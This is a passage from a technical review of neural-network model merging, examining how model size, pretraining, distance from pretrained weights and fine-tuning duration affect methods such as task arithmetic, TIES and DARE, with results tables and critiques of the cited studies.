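| Gemma-2 2B, pretrained | 70.8 (61.7–76.8) | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2 9B, pretrained | 90.2 (87.2–92.7) | 74.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, pretrained | 69.2 (57.0–80.7) | 93.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 83.6 (78.7–91.7) | 74.7 |
| Gemma-2 2B, instruction-tuned | 89.2 (84.3–91.6) | 101.7 |
| Gemma-2 9B, instruction-tuned | 99.3 (88.2–106.5) | 90.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 95.1 (91.6–98.6) | 92.2 |
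| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90.9 (85.4–95.2) | 86.4 |

The larger model has higher normalised performance in three of the four pairs, and the difference is large for the pretrained models. He et al. suggest that smaller models have less capacity, so their tasks compete more for the same weights.

They also write that "all merging methods achieve higher normalized performance on larger models", but their results for the instruction-tuned Llama models contradict this. The smaller merged model had higher normalised performance under all nine methods, although the larger one had higher average raw accuracy under all nine. Much of the larger model's shortfall in normalised performance probably comes from instruction following, where even its raw score was lower than the smaller model's under every method, by between 0.4 and 21.8 points. As with the T5 models merged by TIES, the larger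 merged model is the better one to use, but it lost more performance relative to its experts.

Instruction tuning made about as much difference as size for Gemma and more for Llama. Replacing the smaller pretrained Llama with the larger one added 14 points of normalised performance, while replacing it with the instruction-tuned version of the same size added 26. For Gemma, the larger model added 19 points and instruction tuning added 18. These results agree with the comparison of the two versions of the 8-billion-parameter PaLM-2 and share its weakness, which is that the instruction-tuned models could already do more of the tasks before merging.

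A normalised score can also be high because the experts are weak. With the larger instruction-tuned Gemma, several methods scored above 100%, so their merged models did better than the experts on average. The experts may have complemented each other, or fine-tuning may have left some of them worse at their own tasks than they should have been.

At the larger sizes, the gap between the best and worst methods narrowed for the pretrained models, from 15 to 6 points for Gemma and from 24 to 13 for Llama. It widened for the instruction-tuned models, from 7 to 18 points for Gemma and from 7 to 10 for Llama. Methods may converge consistently only well above 9 billion parameters. Convergence may also be limited to averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, which are more alike than the methods in MergeBench. Wang and colleagues compared those four and found that, at 32 billion parameters, the losses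 for task arithmetic and TIES were within about 2.5% of the loss for plain averaging, with either two or nine experts.

More surprisingly, the last column shows that the larger merged model in every pair kept less of its base model's general ability, by around 20 percentage points for the pretrained models. If larger models were simply more robust to merging, we would expect them to keep more.

A likely reason is that He and colleagues fine-tuned the two sizes differently. They used a learning rate of 0.00001 for the models with 2 and 3 billion parameters and 0.00005 for those with 8 and 9 billion, so the larger models took bigger steps and may have moved further from their starting weights. The larger models' mathematics experts also had an extra stage of reinforcement learning. These differences in training could explain the loss of general ability and perhaps the exception among the instruction-tuned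 Llama models. They also make it harder to attribute any of the differences in results to size.

### How much of the advantage comes from size itself?

In the abstract of the first version of their paper, released in 2024, Yadav and colleagues wrote that larger models make merging easier. In the published 2025 version, they changed this to say that larger models "perform better when merged". The newer wording is easier to defend, because a merged model can perform better simply by starting from a better base model.

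The scaling law doesn't separate these possibilities. According to the theory behind it, the floor is the base model's loss plus the effect of moving from the base model towards the average expert, and only the second part has to do with merging. Wang and colleagues fitted the floor as a whole. Because the base model's loss falls with size, the floor would fall even if the effect of merging were the same at every size. The tail depends only on merging, and it hardly changed with size except on code.

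Normalised scores come closer to isolating the effect of merging, but larger base models start from higher scores. Measuring how much of the gap between the base model and the experts is closed by merging corrects for this. When eight CLIP experts are merged, normalised accuracy rises with model size, from 76.5% to 80.0% to 88.8% over three sizes. The largest model still does better than the smallest after the correction, closing roughly 64% of the gap compared with 49%. A better starting point therefore does not explain all of the largest model's advantage, at least for these image models.

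Another problem is that the evidence comes from few model families. PaLM-2 and Qwen2.5 supply most of it above 9 billion parameters, and models within a family differ in more than size. Across releases, smaller models can even merge better than larger ones. When Wang and colleagues merged nine publicly shared experts built on Llama 3.2 3B, the loss was 0.722, compared with 0.733 for nine built on the larger but older Llama 3 8B. They attribute this to the newer release being more capable, but the experts also differed, so the comparison can't show which of these factors outweighed size.

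How far fine-tuning moves the weights is perhaps the hardest factor to rule out. A larger, better-trained model may need a smaller change, relative to the scale of its weights, to learn the same task. Its experts would then stay closer together and interfere less, so size would help only indirectly. Wang and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data at every size, whereas He and colleagues raised the learning rate for larger models. Neither choice ensures that the weights move equally far at every size. A better test would fine-tune several sizes of one model family until their weights had moved the same relative distance and their experts had made similar gains, then compare how much of those gains remained after merging.

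## Does better pretraining help, apart from size?

Larger models also learn more from pretraining, so comparing models of different sizes can't isolate the effect of pretraining. One way to isolate it is to compare networks of the same size with and without pretraining.

### Merging experts that started from random weights

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested the effect of pretraining on three vision transformers (ViTs), the networks that process images in CLIP. They fine-tuned the pretrained versions on eight image classification tasks and merged the experts by task arithmetic, with λ tuned on held-out data. They then repeated the experiment without pretraining, starting all eight experts of each size from the same random weights.

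The table gives average accuracy over the eight tasks, in per cent. Guessing would score about 5%.

| Network | Random start: before training | Random start: experts | Random start: merged | Pretrained start: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 5.3 | 48.5 | 5.5 | 71.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4.8 | 40.6 | 4.5 | 75.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | 5.2 | 18.0 | 4.8 | 85.1 |

The ViT-B/32 experts that started from random weights classified nearly half of the test images correctly on their own tasks, but the merged model did no better than chance. Size didn't help either. ViT-L/14, the largest of the three models, merges best when pretrained, but without pretraining it had the weakest experts, probably because it overfitted, and its merged model also performed at chance.

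Both halves of the experiment use the same architecture, size and tasks, so size alone evidently doesn't make a large transformer merge well. This agrees with what Frankle and colleagues found for copies that shared only their random starting weights.

But removing pretraining changes several things at once. The experts are much weaker than pretrained CLIP experts, which score over 90% on these tasks. Each expert also has to learn general visual features from scratch along with its own task, so the experts' weights probably end up much further apart relative to where they started. And the training recipe, 2,000 steps at a low learning rate, was meant for fine-tuning. Longer training would have produced better experts but also given them more time to drift apart.

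Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that the merges failed because the networks lacked weight disentanglement, and not because they couldn't learn the tasks. They measure this with a *disentanglement error*. For two tasks, it is

error = P₁(θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ and θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ disagree) + P₂(θ₀ + λ₂τ₂ and θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ disagree)

where P₁ is the share of task 1's images on which the two models predict different classes, and P₂ is the same for task 2. An error of zero means that adding the other task's vector never changes a prediction. For the pretrained ViT-B/32 the error was low in a region around the base model, while for the randomly initialised one it was high for every pair of tasks they plotted. This is a useful description of the failure, but it doesn't really explain it. If adding a second task vector ruins the predictions on the first task, the error is high by definition.

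In the same experiment, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also trained the tangent approximation of each random network. Its output is exactly linear in its weights, so the changes that different task vectors make to the output add up. The experts reached 25–28% accuracy, but the merged models reached only 4–6%. Merging can therefore fail without any complicated interaction between weights. It is enough that each task vector also changes the outputs on the other tasks' images, and pretraining seems to prevent this.

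The same paper also reports results for a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ordinary ImageNet classification. Merging eight experts gave an average accuracy of 54.9%, compared with 75.5% for the CLIP version of the same architecture. (The paper also gives a normalised score of 52.2%, which must be a mistake, because dividing by an expert's accuracy can't make the number smaller.) This suggests that the kind of pretraining matters, as well as whether there is any. However, CLIP can build an output layer for a new task from the names of its classes, while the ImageNet model had to learn a new one from random weights. As with BERT, that extra learning could itself push the experts' weights further apart.

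### Facts that the base model almost knew

*Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps one base model and examines why some of its experts, trained with LoRA, retain more of their performance after merging than others. LoRA reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by freezing the base model and learning a small correction to some of its weight matrices, written as the product of two thin matrices. This correction, called an adapter, serves as the task vector.

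They define an adapter's *mergeability score* as its average performance on its own task after merging with randomly chosen partners:

S(τ) = average over partner sets P of f(θ₀ + M({τ} ∪ P))

Here τ is the adapter, M is the method that merges τ and its partners into one update, and f measures performance on τ's task. The main method was KnOTS, which rewrites the adapters in a shared set of directions before merging them.

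In the first experiment, each adapter taught a single fact. Rahamim and colleagues took 1,931 questions from PopQA, a set of trivia questions about people, places and works, and gave Llama 3.2 3B eight possible answers to each. The model already answered 1,107 correctly. For each of the other 824, they trained an adapter on the Wikipedia article about the question's subject, and 639 of these adapters corrected the answer. They then merged each one with 50 others, and repeated this five or ten times with different adapters. The score is the share of these merges in which the model still answered the question correctly.

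Some facts survived far more reliably than others, and the difference was larger than chance would explain. The best predictor was how close the base model had been to the right answer. To illustrate with made-up numbers, a correction would probably survive if the base model gave its most likely answer a probability of 0.30 and the correct one 0.25, but probably not if the probabilities were 0.60 and 0.02. Qwen2.5 3B showed the same pattern.

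The second experiment used whole tasks. From a public collection of Mistral 7B adapters, the researchers selected the 81 that scored at least 99% on their own tasks and merged each with ten others at a time. Adapters for tasks that the base model already did well scored higher after merging.

The evidence from whole tasks is weaker than it looks because it has the same problem as normalised performance. If merging erased everything the adapters had learned, a task on which the base model scores 90% would still get a mergeability score of 0.90, and one on which it scores 20% would get 0.20. Some correlation between base accuracy and mergeability is therefore guaranteed.

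The trivia questions avoid this because the base model got all 639 wrong, so they are the better evidence that prior knowledge helps. Even so, if the base model was already close to the right answer, a small change would be enough to correct it, and the correction might survive even if merging weakened it a lot. The corrections that survived had also raised the probability of the right answer by more during training, so they could lose more of that gain and still hold. Both effects would make a fact more likely to survive merging without making its adapter any more compatible with the others.

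The trend also has exceptions. Among facts that survived every merge, the correct answer ranked lower in the base model's list than expected from the trend. The trend disappeared when adapters for Qwen2.5 were combined by plain averaging, perhaps because nearly every fact then survived either all of the merges or none. It held under TIES, and it generally held with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA.

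Rahamim and colleagues also checked whether larger updates merge worse. For the trivia adapters, mergeability had a correlation of only 0.10 with the norm (overall size) of the update and 0.09 with its largest singular value, which measures the size of the change in its strongest direction. But they had trained all of these adapters in the same way, on one matrix in one layer, and the average norms for different scores ranged only from 14.7 to 15.3. The updates were too similar in size for these correlations to show much about whether size matters.

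Update sizes varied more among the 81 task adapters. Adapters that scored below 0.2 had an average norm of 1.15, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 in the other groups, and there was no clear trend above 0.2. So unusually large updates may be a bad sign, even if ordinary differences in size mean little. They could also result from unfamiliar tasks, since a model presumably has to change more to learn something it knows little about.

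If merging mainly hurts tasks on which the base model does poorly, one could give those tasks' adapters more weight. Rahamim and colleagues tried this on two tasks with low base accuracy and two with high base accuracy. The low-accuracy tasks kept more of their performance than under plain averaging, and the high-accuracy tasks lost little or nothing. Four tasks are too few to recommend the method, but it is easy to try because it needs only the base model's accuracy on each task.

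### Does mergeability belong to one model or to a pair?

Rahamim and colleagues concluded that mergeability depends mostly on the adapter itself. They took adapters that had survived every merge and combined them with partners from each range of scores. The survivors' accuracy stayed almost constant whether the partners were robust or fragile.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) dispute this conclusion in *Demystifying Mergeability*. They fine-tuned CLIP on each of 20 image classification tasks and merged all 190 pairs of the resulting experts with five methods: plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and TSV, which reduces the overlap between the main directions of the task vectors. For each pair, they computed 28 measures of how the two experts relate, such as the distance between their task vectors and the similarity of their internal activations. They fitted a weighted sum of these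 measures to predict each pair's normalised performance after merging.

To test the predictions, they left out all 19 pairs that involved one task, fitted the weights on the other 171 pairs, and repeated this for every task. Predicted and actual performance had a correlation of 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the method and image patch size. The measures therefore account for roughly a fifth to a half of the variation in performance.

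Which measures mattered depended on the method. On average, two methods shared 64% of their five most important measures, and the 28 weights had the same sign in both 79% of the time. Zhou and colleagues infer that a pair can merge well under one method and badly under another.

Some of this may come from the scale of the task vectors, though, rather than from other differences between the methods. For a pair of models, plain averaging is task arithmetic with λ = 0.5. Zhou and colleagues fixed λ at 0.3 for task arithmetic, so the two methods differed only in how far they moved from the base model, yet they shared only two of their top five measures. TIES, also scaled by 0.3, had the same top five as task arithmetic, and DARE, which amounts to plain averaging with added randomness, had the same top five as plain averaging.

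The most consistent signal was the distance between the two experts' gradients. A gradient describes how a model's weights should change to reduce its loss fastest. The gradients were estimated from ten images per task. Experts with more distant gradients merged worse under all five methods. Leaving out all gradient-based measures lowered the average correlation by 0.15 for ViT-B/16 and 0.13 for ViT-B/32.

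By itself, however, this distance predicted little. For ViT-B/16, its correlation with performance ranged from −0.06 under TIES to −0.26 under plain averaging. Zhou and colleagues describe the signal as gradient alignment, but the angle between the gradients had almost no correlation with merging success. The distance also grows when either gradient is large, so it may partly reflect how well each expert's weights have converged. When Zhou and colleagues penalised large gradients during fine-tuning, average normalised performance rose from 93.0% to 93.4%, though it fell slightly for TIES.

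The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they score merges differently. Rahamim and colleagues measure the result for only one adapter, while Zhou and colleagues average the results for both experts. Suppose expert A always keeps all of its accuracy. If its partner B keeps 70%, the pair scores 85%, and if its partner C keeps 96%, the pair scores 98%. The pair's score depends heavily on the partner, even though A's accuracy never changes.

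The number of partners matters too. Random sets of 50 adapters are much alike, because each will contain some that clash with a given adapter and many that don't. But in a merge of two models, the partner supplies half of the change. Rahamim and colleagues found that when they merged only about five adapters, the ones with higher scores didn't reliably do better. Their test of different partners also used only adapters that had already survived every merge, which are the least likely to depend on what they are merged with.

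So an adapter's average robustness can be meaningful even though the result of a particular merge also depends on its partner. One could measure how much each contributes by giving each of the 20 image experts a single robustness number and checking how much of the variation among the 190 pairs these numbers explain, but neither paper does this. Zhou and colleagues' 28 measures don't include the base model's accuracy on each task, so their results aren't evidence against the claim that prior knowledge helps.

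### More steps of pretraining

If knowledge from pretraining helps merging, longer pretraining might help too. Training the experts for longer is a separate matter, and it often makes merging worse. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports this result for prolonged expert training across several architectures and methods, and Crisostomi found no benefit from merging fully trained experts over experts trained for a single pass through the data. The effect also depends on the merging method. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), the maths accuracy of merged 4-billion-parameter models fell from 64.8% to 20.3% under plain averaging as expert training increased from a quarter of the standard length to five times the standard length. Under TIES, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 66.7% between a quarter and three times the standard length.

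To study longer pretraining while keeping size and architecture the same, Kwok and colleagues used checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different points in a single pretraining run. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint and, as in their experiments from random weights, changed one copy's weights once. The change was either random noise or an extra training step on different examples, and they scaled it to a chosen fraction of the size of the network's initial weights. After fine-tuning, they measured the loss barrier on the training data at 11 points between the copies.

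In small vision models, more pretraining made the copies more stable. A ResNet-50 was pretrained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The reverse order was also tested. Copies of a checkpoint from the first 0.24% of pretraining behaved much like networks trained from scratch. With the final checkpoint, changes of up to 1% left barriers of 0.01 or less. The same was true of a checkpoint from about 30% of the way through, so by this test most of the benefit was already present at that point. The choice of pretraining task also mattered, since moving from 100 classes to ten was more stable than moving from ten to 100.

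More pretraining sometimes led to larger barriers in language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on five tasks from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. The last checkpoint produced the largest barriers on two tasks, QNLI (judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and RTE (judging whether one passage implies another). Yet it also gave the highest accuracy after fine-tuning on QNLI, at 91%, compared with 89% from 200,000 steps and 84% from 20,000.

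They suggest that BERT may have overfitted its pretraining data and become brittle. They cite as a hint that the last checkpoint had the lowest accuracy on QNLI and RTE before any fine-tuning. But those accuracies were all between 44% and 54% on questions with two possible answers, presumably because the output layer was still untrained, so the differences mean very little.

The same thing happened with OLMo-1B, a larger and more modern model. It has about a billion parameters and is decoder-only, meaning that it predicts text one token at a time, as current chatbots do. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned it on school maths problems from checkpoints at 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and the later checkpoints gave higher barriers. A vision transformer with extra training on ImageNet after its main pretraining had barriers about ten times as high as the same model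 without it. That comparison doesn't isolate the amount of pretraining as well, because the extra training used a different dataset.

These results give reason to doubt that more tokens always make a model easier to merge, but they don't show that merging itself gets worse. The two copies always learned the same task, so the barrier doesn't measure interference between tasks. A low barrier is also of little use if both models are poor. An OLMo that has seen only 4 billion tokens has barely begun pretraining, so averaging two copies of it won't produce a good maths model even if the barrier is low. Higher barriers after a single change to the weights also don't rule out that the basin around the base model widens during pretraining, because the width of the basin is a different measurement.

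### Which kind of better pretraining matters?

The number of pretraining steps is a poor guide to how well models merge. Some pretraining helps enormously, as the randomly initialised ViTs show, but for language models the benefit of more steps is uncertain and may depend on the task.

More evidence supports the idea that a base model merges better if it has zero-shot skill, meaning it is already good at the tasks before fine-tuning. The three pretrained CLIP models averaged 48.4%, 55.2% and 64.4% zero-shot accuracy on the eight image tasks, compared with about 5% for the random networks. The instruction-tuned PaLM-2 model with 8 billion parameters also kept far more of its experts' performance than the plain one. In both cases, however, the more skilled base models also had a higher floor, and they differed from the less skilled ones in more than skill.

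The best evidence that better pretraining helps, apart from size, is that merging works better when the base model already knows something about what the expert has to learn. In the trivia experiment, the facts that the model almost knew survived more often, even though every fact had the same base model, training recipe and floor of zero. When choosing between two base models of the same size, their accuracy on the relevant tasks is therefore probably a better guide than the number of tokens each was trained on.

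This is still a correlation across facts within one model, and the facts a model almost knows may differ from the others in other ways, such as how often they appear on the internet. A controlled experiment would choose half of the facts at random, mention them briefly in additional pretraining so that the model nearly learns them, and then train and merge adapters for all the facts. If the chosen half survived merging more often, prior knowledge would be the cause.

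## How far from the pretrained weights can a fine-tuned model go and still merge?

A base model that already knows something about a task may have to change less to learn it, which could be one reason why prior knowledge helps merging. This raises the question of whether there is a distance from the base model beyond which experts stop merging well. People often put a bad merge down to experts that "trained too long" or "drifted too far", but these are different explanations. They involve three quantities:

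- **Duration** is the number of training steps.
- **Length** is the size of the task vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It is the straight-line distance between the expert and the base model.
- **Direction** is the pattern of the change, regardless of its size. The usual way to compare two directions is cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

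Two experts trained for the same length of time can end up at very different distances from the base model, for instance because one used a higher learning rate. Experts at equal distances can also merge differently, depending on the directions of their task vectors. If two task vectors of length 10 are perpendicular, their sum has a length of about 14 and preserves both in full. If they point in opposite directions, they cancel out and the merged model is the base model.

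Most task vectors are only a very small fraction of the length of the pretrained weights they modify (*Task Vector Bases*, 2025). The same paper reports that two CLIP models pretrained separately on the same data lie much further apart than either does from its own fine-tuned copies. Much of the evidence on merging image models comes from especially short task vectors. *Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, for models of the same size, the longest task vector among the 20 tasks of the usual CLIP benchmark has length 2.79, while the shortest among four tasks from a more varied set has length 12.

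### How far can the weights move at random?

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured how much random change a language model can withstand. They drew each entry of a vector δ from a standard normal distribution and tested the model θ + αδ at increasing values of α. In d dimensions, nearly all such vectors have a length close to √d, so the model moves about α√d. For a model with 7 billion parameters, √d is about 84,000, so α = 0.001 moves it by about 84.

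The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B scored exactly the same on general knowledge and maths benchmarks up to α = 0.0015. Its coding score changed as follows:

| α | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate distance | 0 | 84 | 167 | 251 | 335 | 418 | 502 |
| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues call the region before the collapse a basin and describe the scores inside it as unchanged. For coding this is true only near the centre, since the score fell 14 points before it collapsed. Their formal definition allows for such a decline. A model has a "σ-basin" on a benchmark if adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every weight lowers its expected score by no more than a chosen amount. Easier benchmarks generally had wider basins.

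Different random directions gave almost identical curves. Llama 3.1 8B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model also had basins. Among six sizes of Qwen2.5, the 0.5-billion-parameter model had hardly any flat region, and the 32-billion-parameter model's flat region was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's.

The region also widened during pretraining, but Chen and colleagues tracked this in only one small model, a GPT-2 with 127 million parameters. They cite Springer and colleagues (2025), who suggest that very long pretraining makes language models less robust to random noise. Kwok and colleagues' results for BERT and OLMo also suggest this, so it is unclear whether the region keeps widening in large models.

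Pretraining can widen the low-loss region around a model's weights without changing the model's size. Chen and colleagues made a GPT-2 model much more resistant to random noise in its weights by adding such noise throughout pretraining. They then fine-tuned this model and an ordinary one on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with responses. The loss on the original pretraining data rose by 0.40 for the noise-trained model and 0.55 for the ordinary one. A wider region thus seems to help a model keep its earlier abilities, which a merged model must also do. But Chen and colleagues didn't merge any models, so this evidence is only indirect.

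### Why the basin is not a safe radius for merging

The flat floor appears when answers are scored as right or wrong. Suppose the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The model still gives that answer, so its score doesn't change, but its loss on the question rises from 0.11 to 0.51. When Chen and colleagues used likelihood instead, the curve was smooth. The loss of the ordinary GPT-2 model was 3.05 without noise, and 3.07, 3.13, 3.29, 3.68 and 4.62 as α rose from 0.005 to 0.025 in steps of 0.005. The loss rises faster as α grows, but the curve has no sharp edge where the basin ends.

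They argue that the flat floor is more than an effect of scoring. On one prompt, models with different random noise worded their answers differently but kept the same meaning. The argument is reasonable, but one prompt is little evidence. For merging, the flat floor means that two models can be separated by a noticeable loss barrier even though every model on the line between them scores well on a benchmark.

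Another problem is that fine-tuning doesn't move the weights at random. Chen and colleagues rescaled the weight changes from real fine-tuning and measured how the scores changed. For an official long-context version of Qwen2.5 7B, the curve was similar to the curve for random directions. Fine-tuning on Alpaca gave a narrower, sharper curve. A direction chosen to do as much damage as possible ruined every score almost immediately.

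The GPT-2 results suggest that fine-tuning can do far more damage than random noise that moves the weights the same distance. Random noise that moved the weights by about 56 raised the loss on the pretraining data by 0.02. Fine-tuning on C4, a large collection of web text, raised it by 0.46 after moving the weights by only about 0.6, if the units in the paper are right. Chen and colleagues propose the damage from random noise as an upper bound on the damage from ordinary fine-tuning, because training should be less harmful than noise. These figures contradict that bound at equal distances, but resistance to noise may still help predict which of two models will forget less.

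This also affects how to read their list of real fine-tuning distances. They put the basin radius of a 7-billion-parameter model at about 251, which corresponds to σ = 0.003.

| Starting model | Compared with | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuned on Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuned on Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Official long-context version | 152 |
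| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | DeepSeek's distilled version | 359 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 1,821 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that all the common kinds of fine-tuning stay inside the basin, but DeepSeek's model lies well outside it. That distance doesn't make it a bad model, because training moved the weights in a direction that improved it. An expert well inside the basin's radius may still have lost abilities that random noise would have left intact. The radius is therefore a poor limit for merging, but fine-tuned copies vary so widely in their distance from the pretrained weights that it is misleading to treat them as one kind of thing.

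### Training experts for longer

In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues tested how the length of fine-tuning affects merging. They trained experts for 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2,048 steps, then merged those trained for the same number of steps. For vision they used CLIP ViT-B/32 and the usual eight classification tasks, and for language they used T5-Base and seven tasks, including question answering and recognising paraphrases.

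They compared raw accuracy, because a poor model merged from barely trained experts can still have a high normalised score.

| | Accuracy at 256 steps (%) | Accuracy at 2,048 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision: experts | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| Vision: task arithmetic | 72.7 | 69.8 |
| Vision: TIES | 75.8 | 73.8 |
| Vision: DARE | 72.6 | 69.6 |
| Language: experts | 78.2 | 81.9 |
| Language: task arithmetic | 73.7 | 70.1 |
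| Language: TIES | 75.7 | 72.2 |

The experts kept improving with more training, but most merges were best at around 256 steps. By 2,048 steps, the three vision merges in the table had lost two to three points. In language, every method except plain averaging lost between 2.4 and 4.6 points. Three newer methods, which work on the main directions of change in each weight matrix, lost only 0.6 to 1.2 points in vision. Task arithmetic with 256-step language experts beat TIES with 2,048-step ones, so choosing a better checkpoint can help more than choosing a better merging method.

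Plain averaging was the least accurate method throughout, but it did not get worse with longer training. This is probably because it multiplies each of the eight task vectors by a fixed 1/8. When the task vectors are short, this scaling keeps the merged model close to the base model, and longer training partly compensates by lengthening the vectors.

Larger models followed the same pattern. Task arithmetic on CLIP ViT-L/14 peaked at 85.6% accuracy after 512 steps and fell to 84.0% by 2,048. In T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, merging accuracy also peaked and then declined, though it was generally higher than in the small model. BERT was more sensitive to longer training, with TIES accuracy falling from 69.0% at 32 steps to 58.5% at 2,048. Merging accuracy fell more with LoRA. In vision, TIES lost more than 16 points after its peak at 128 steps, while the LoRA experts gained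 about one. Adapters with a higher rank (larger matrices, which allow more complex changes to the weights) lost less.

The 256-step figure depends on the task, so it is not a general limit. Horoi and colleagues also stopped each T5 expert separately when its validation accuracy levelled off, which took 485 steps on average and varied a lot between tasks. These experts were as accurate as the ones trained for 2,048 steps, but they merged better. Merging them gave 75.0% with task arithmetic and 76.9% with TIES, both higher than at any stopping point shared by all tasks.

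### Are memorised examples to blame?

Horoi and colleagues attribute the decline to what experts learn late in training. They rated the difficulty of each training image by how far off the model's predictions were after 32 steps. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the images accounted for more than half the total loss, so the model spent the rest of training mostly learning those images.

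To measure memorisation, 40 models were trained on each dataset, each with a different selection of images left out. An image's memorisation score is the difference in confidence in its correct label between models that trained on it and models that didn't. The average score for hard images rose from 0.21 at 256 steps to 0.45 at 2,048, while for easy images it never exceeded 0.01. Merging also caused the most new errors on hard images. More than half of the training images that the experts classified correctly but the merged model got wrong came from the hardest 30%.

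This is good evidence that experts memorise hard examples late in training and that merging loses much of what they memorised. It is weaker evidence that memorisation harms the rest of the merged model. Almost any disturbance would affect hard examples first, because models classify them less securely. When Horoi and colleagues removed the hardest 1% to 10% of images from training, the merged models also got worse. They take this to mean that some memorisation is necessary for good merging, but if memorising hard examples were the main cause of the damage, we might expect removing them to help.

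The proposed link is that memorising unusual examples requires unusual weight changes, which interfere with each other when merged. However, the paper's measurements of interference hardly changed while merging got worse. These measurements compared pairs of vision task vectors, keeping only the largest 20% of entries in each. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the overlap between the two sets of entries rose from 28.8% to 29.5%. The share of entries with opposite signs, out of all those kept in either vector, rose from 7.8% to 8.0%. This small rise seems to come from the greater overlap, since the averages imply that about 46% of the entries kept in both vectors had opposite signs at both 256 and 2,048 steps.

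The length of the task vectors changed much more. Horoi and colleagues report "per-parameter variance" as a measure of disagreement between tasks, but they calculate it around zero, so it is the average squared size of the entries. It rose 6.4-fold between 256 and 2,048 steps, which means the trimmed task vectors became about 2.5 times as long.

The length of the task vectors alone can't explain the decline in task arithmetic's performance, because the scaling coefficient λ was chosen separately for every merge. If every task vector had only become 2.5 times as long, dividing λ by 2.5 would have given the same merged model. The extra damage must come from changes in the vectors' direction or from some tasks' vectors growing more than others, and the interference measurements don't show which.

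### When longer training helps

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, obtained very different results with Qwen 3.5 models of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. They trained one expert each for maths, code, instruction following, multilingual questions and safety. For each expert, they found the training step with the lowest validation loss, the *validation optimum*, and saved checkpoints from a quarter of that number of steps to five times that number.

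Plain averaging worked best with experts trained for less than the optimal duration. At five times that duration, its average score over the four areas other than safety had fallen by 14 to 23 points. TIES kept improving past the optimal duration, peaking at 1.5 to 3 times that duration for the two smaller models and 3 to 5 times for the largest. At its peak, it scored 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than at the optimal duration. Horoi and colleagues found almost the reverse, with plain averaging holding up under long training and TIES getting worse.

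Kozodoi and colleagues compare TIES to a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Each tree overfits its own data, but averaging cancels much of the noise. They hypothesize that TIES similarly removes noise from overtrained experts, by trimming small entries and resolving conflicting signs, while keeping what the experts gained from the extra training.

They also found that the loss barrier between pairs of experts grew steadily with training but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the optimum. They suggest that the low rank of the adapters keeps the experts within the base model's basin, but they didn't train experts without LoRA for comparison. A barrier of 0.35 is not negligible, since it multiplies perplexity by about 1.4 if it refers to the usual loss per token. Plain averaging also deteriorated badly while the barriers were still moderate, so a moderate barrier between each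 pair doesn't ensure a good merge of all five experts.

The two sets of experiments differ in many ways:

| | Horoi and colleagues | Kozodoi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | CLIP, T5 and BERT, up to 3 billion parameters | Qwen 3.5, 0.8 to 4 billion parameters |
| Fine-tuning | Full, and LoRA with rank 8 in the main tests | LoRA with rank 16 on a base model compressed to 4 bits per weight |
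| Duration | Same number of steps for every task | Multiples of each expert's validation optimum |
| Learning rate | Constant for T5, decaying for CLIP | Constant |
| TIES settings | Scale and trimming tuned for each merge | Half of the entries kept, no tuning described |

Neither model size nor the learning rate schedule is likely to explain the disagreement. The largest T5 model is bigger than two of the three Qwen models, and T5 was also trained at a constant rate but still merged worse after long training. The training durations are also comparable, since 256 and 2,048 steps are about half and four times the optimum if the 485 steps of the early-stopped T5 experts are a rough guide to it. The higher rank of the Qwen adapters may account for part of the difference, but in Horoi and colleagues' tests a higher rank reduced the damage from long training without making long training beneficial.

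The TIES settings look like a more promising explanation. With a quarter of the optimal training, the 4-billion-parameter TIES merge scored 60.3% on maths. The base model scored 61.6% and the maths expert at its optimum scored 78.0%, so the merge had gained nothing from the expert. The scale used in the merge may have been too small. If so, longer training would have helped by lengthening the task vectors, as it may have done for plain averaging in the CLIP experiments. Rerunning the TIES merges with a tuned scale at every duration would test this.

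At the validation optimum, the average of the 0.8-billion-parameter experts scored 20.6%, below the base model's 26.1%. Distance from the base would not explain this, because averaging should keep the merged model fairly close to it. The problem may be how the LoRA adapters were averaged. Averaging an adapter's two thin matrices separately gives a different result from averaging their products, and Horoi and colleagues warn that averaging them separately often performs poorly. Kozodoi and colleagues do not make clear which method they used.

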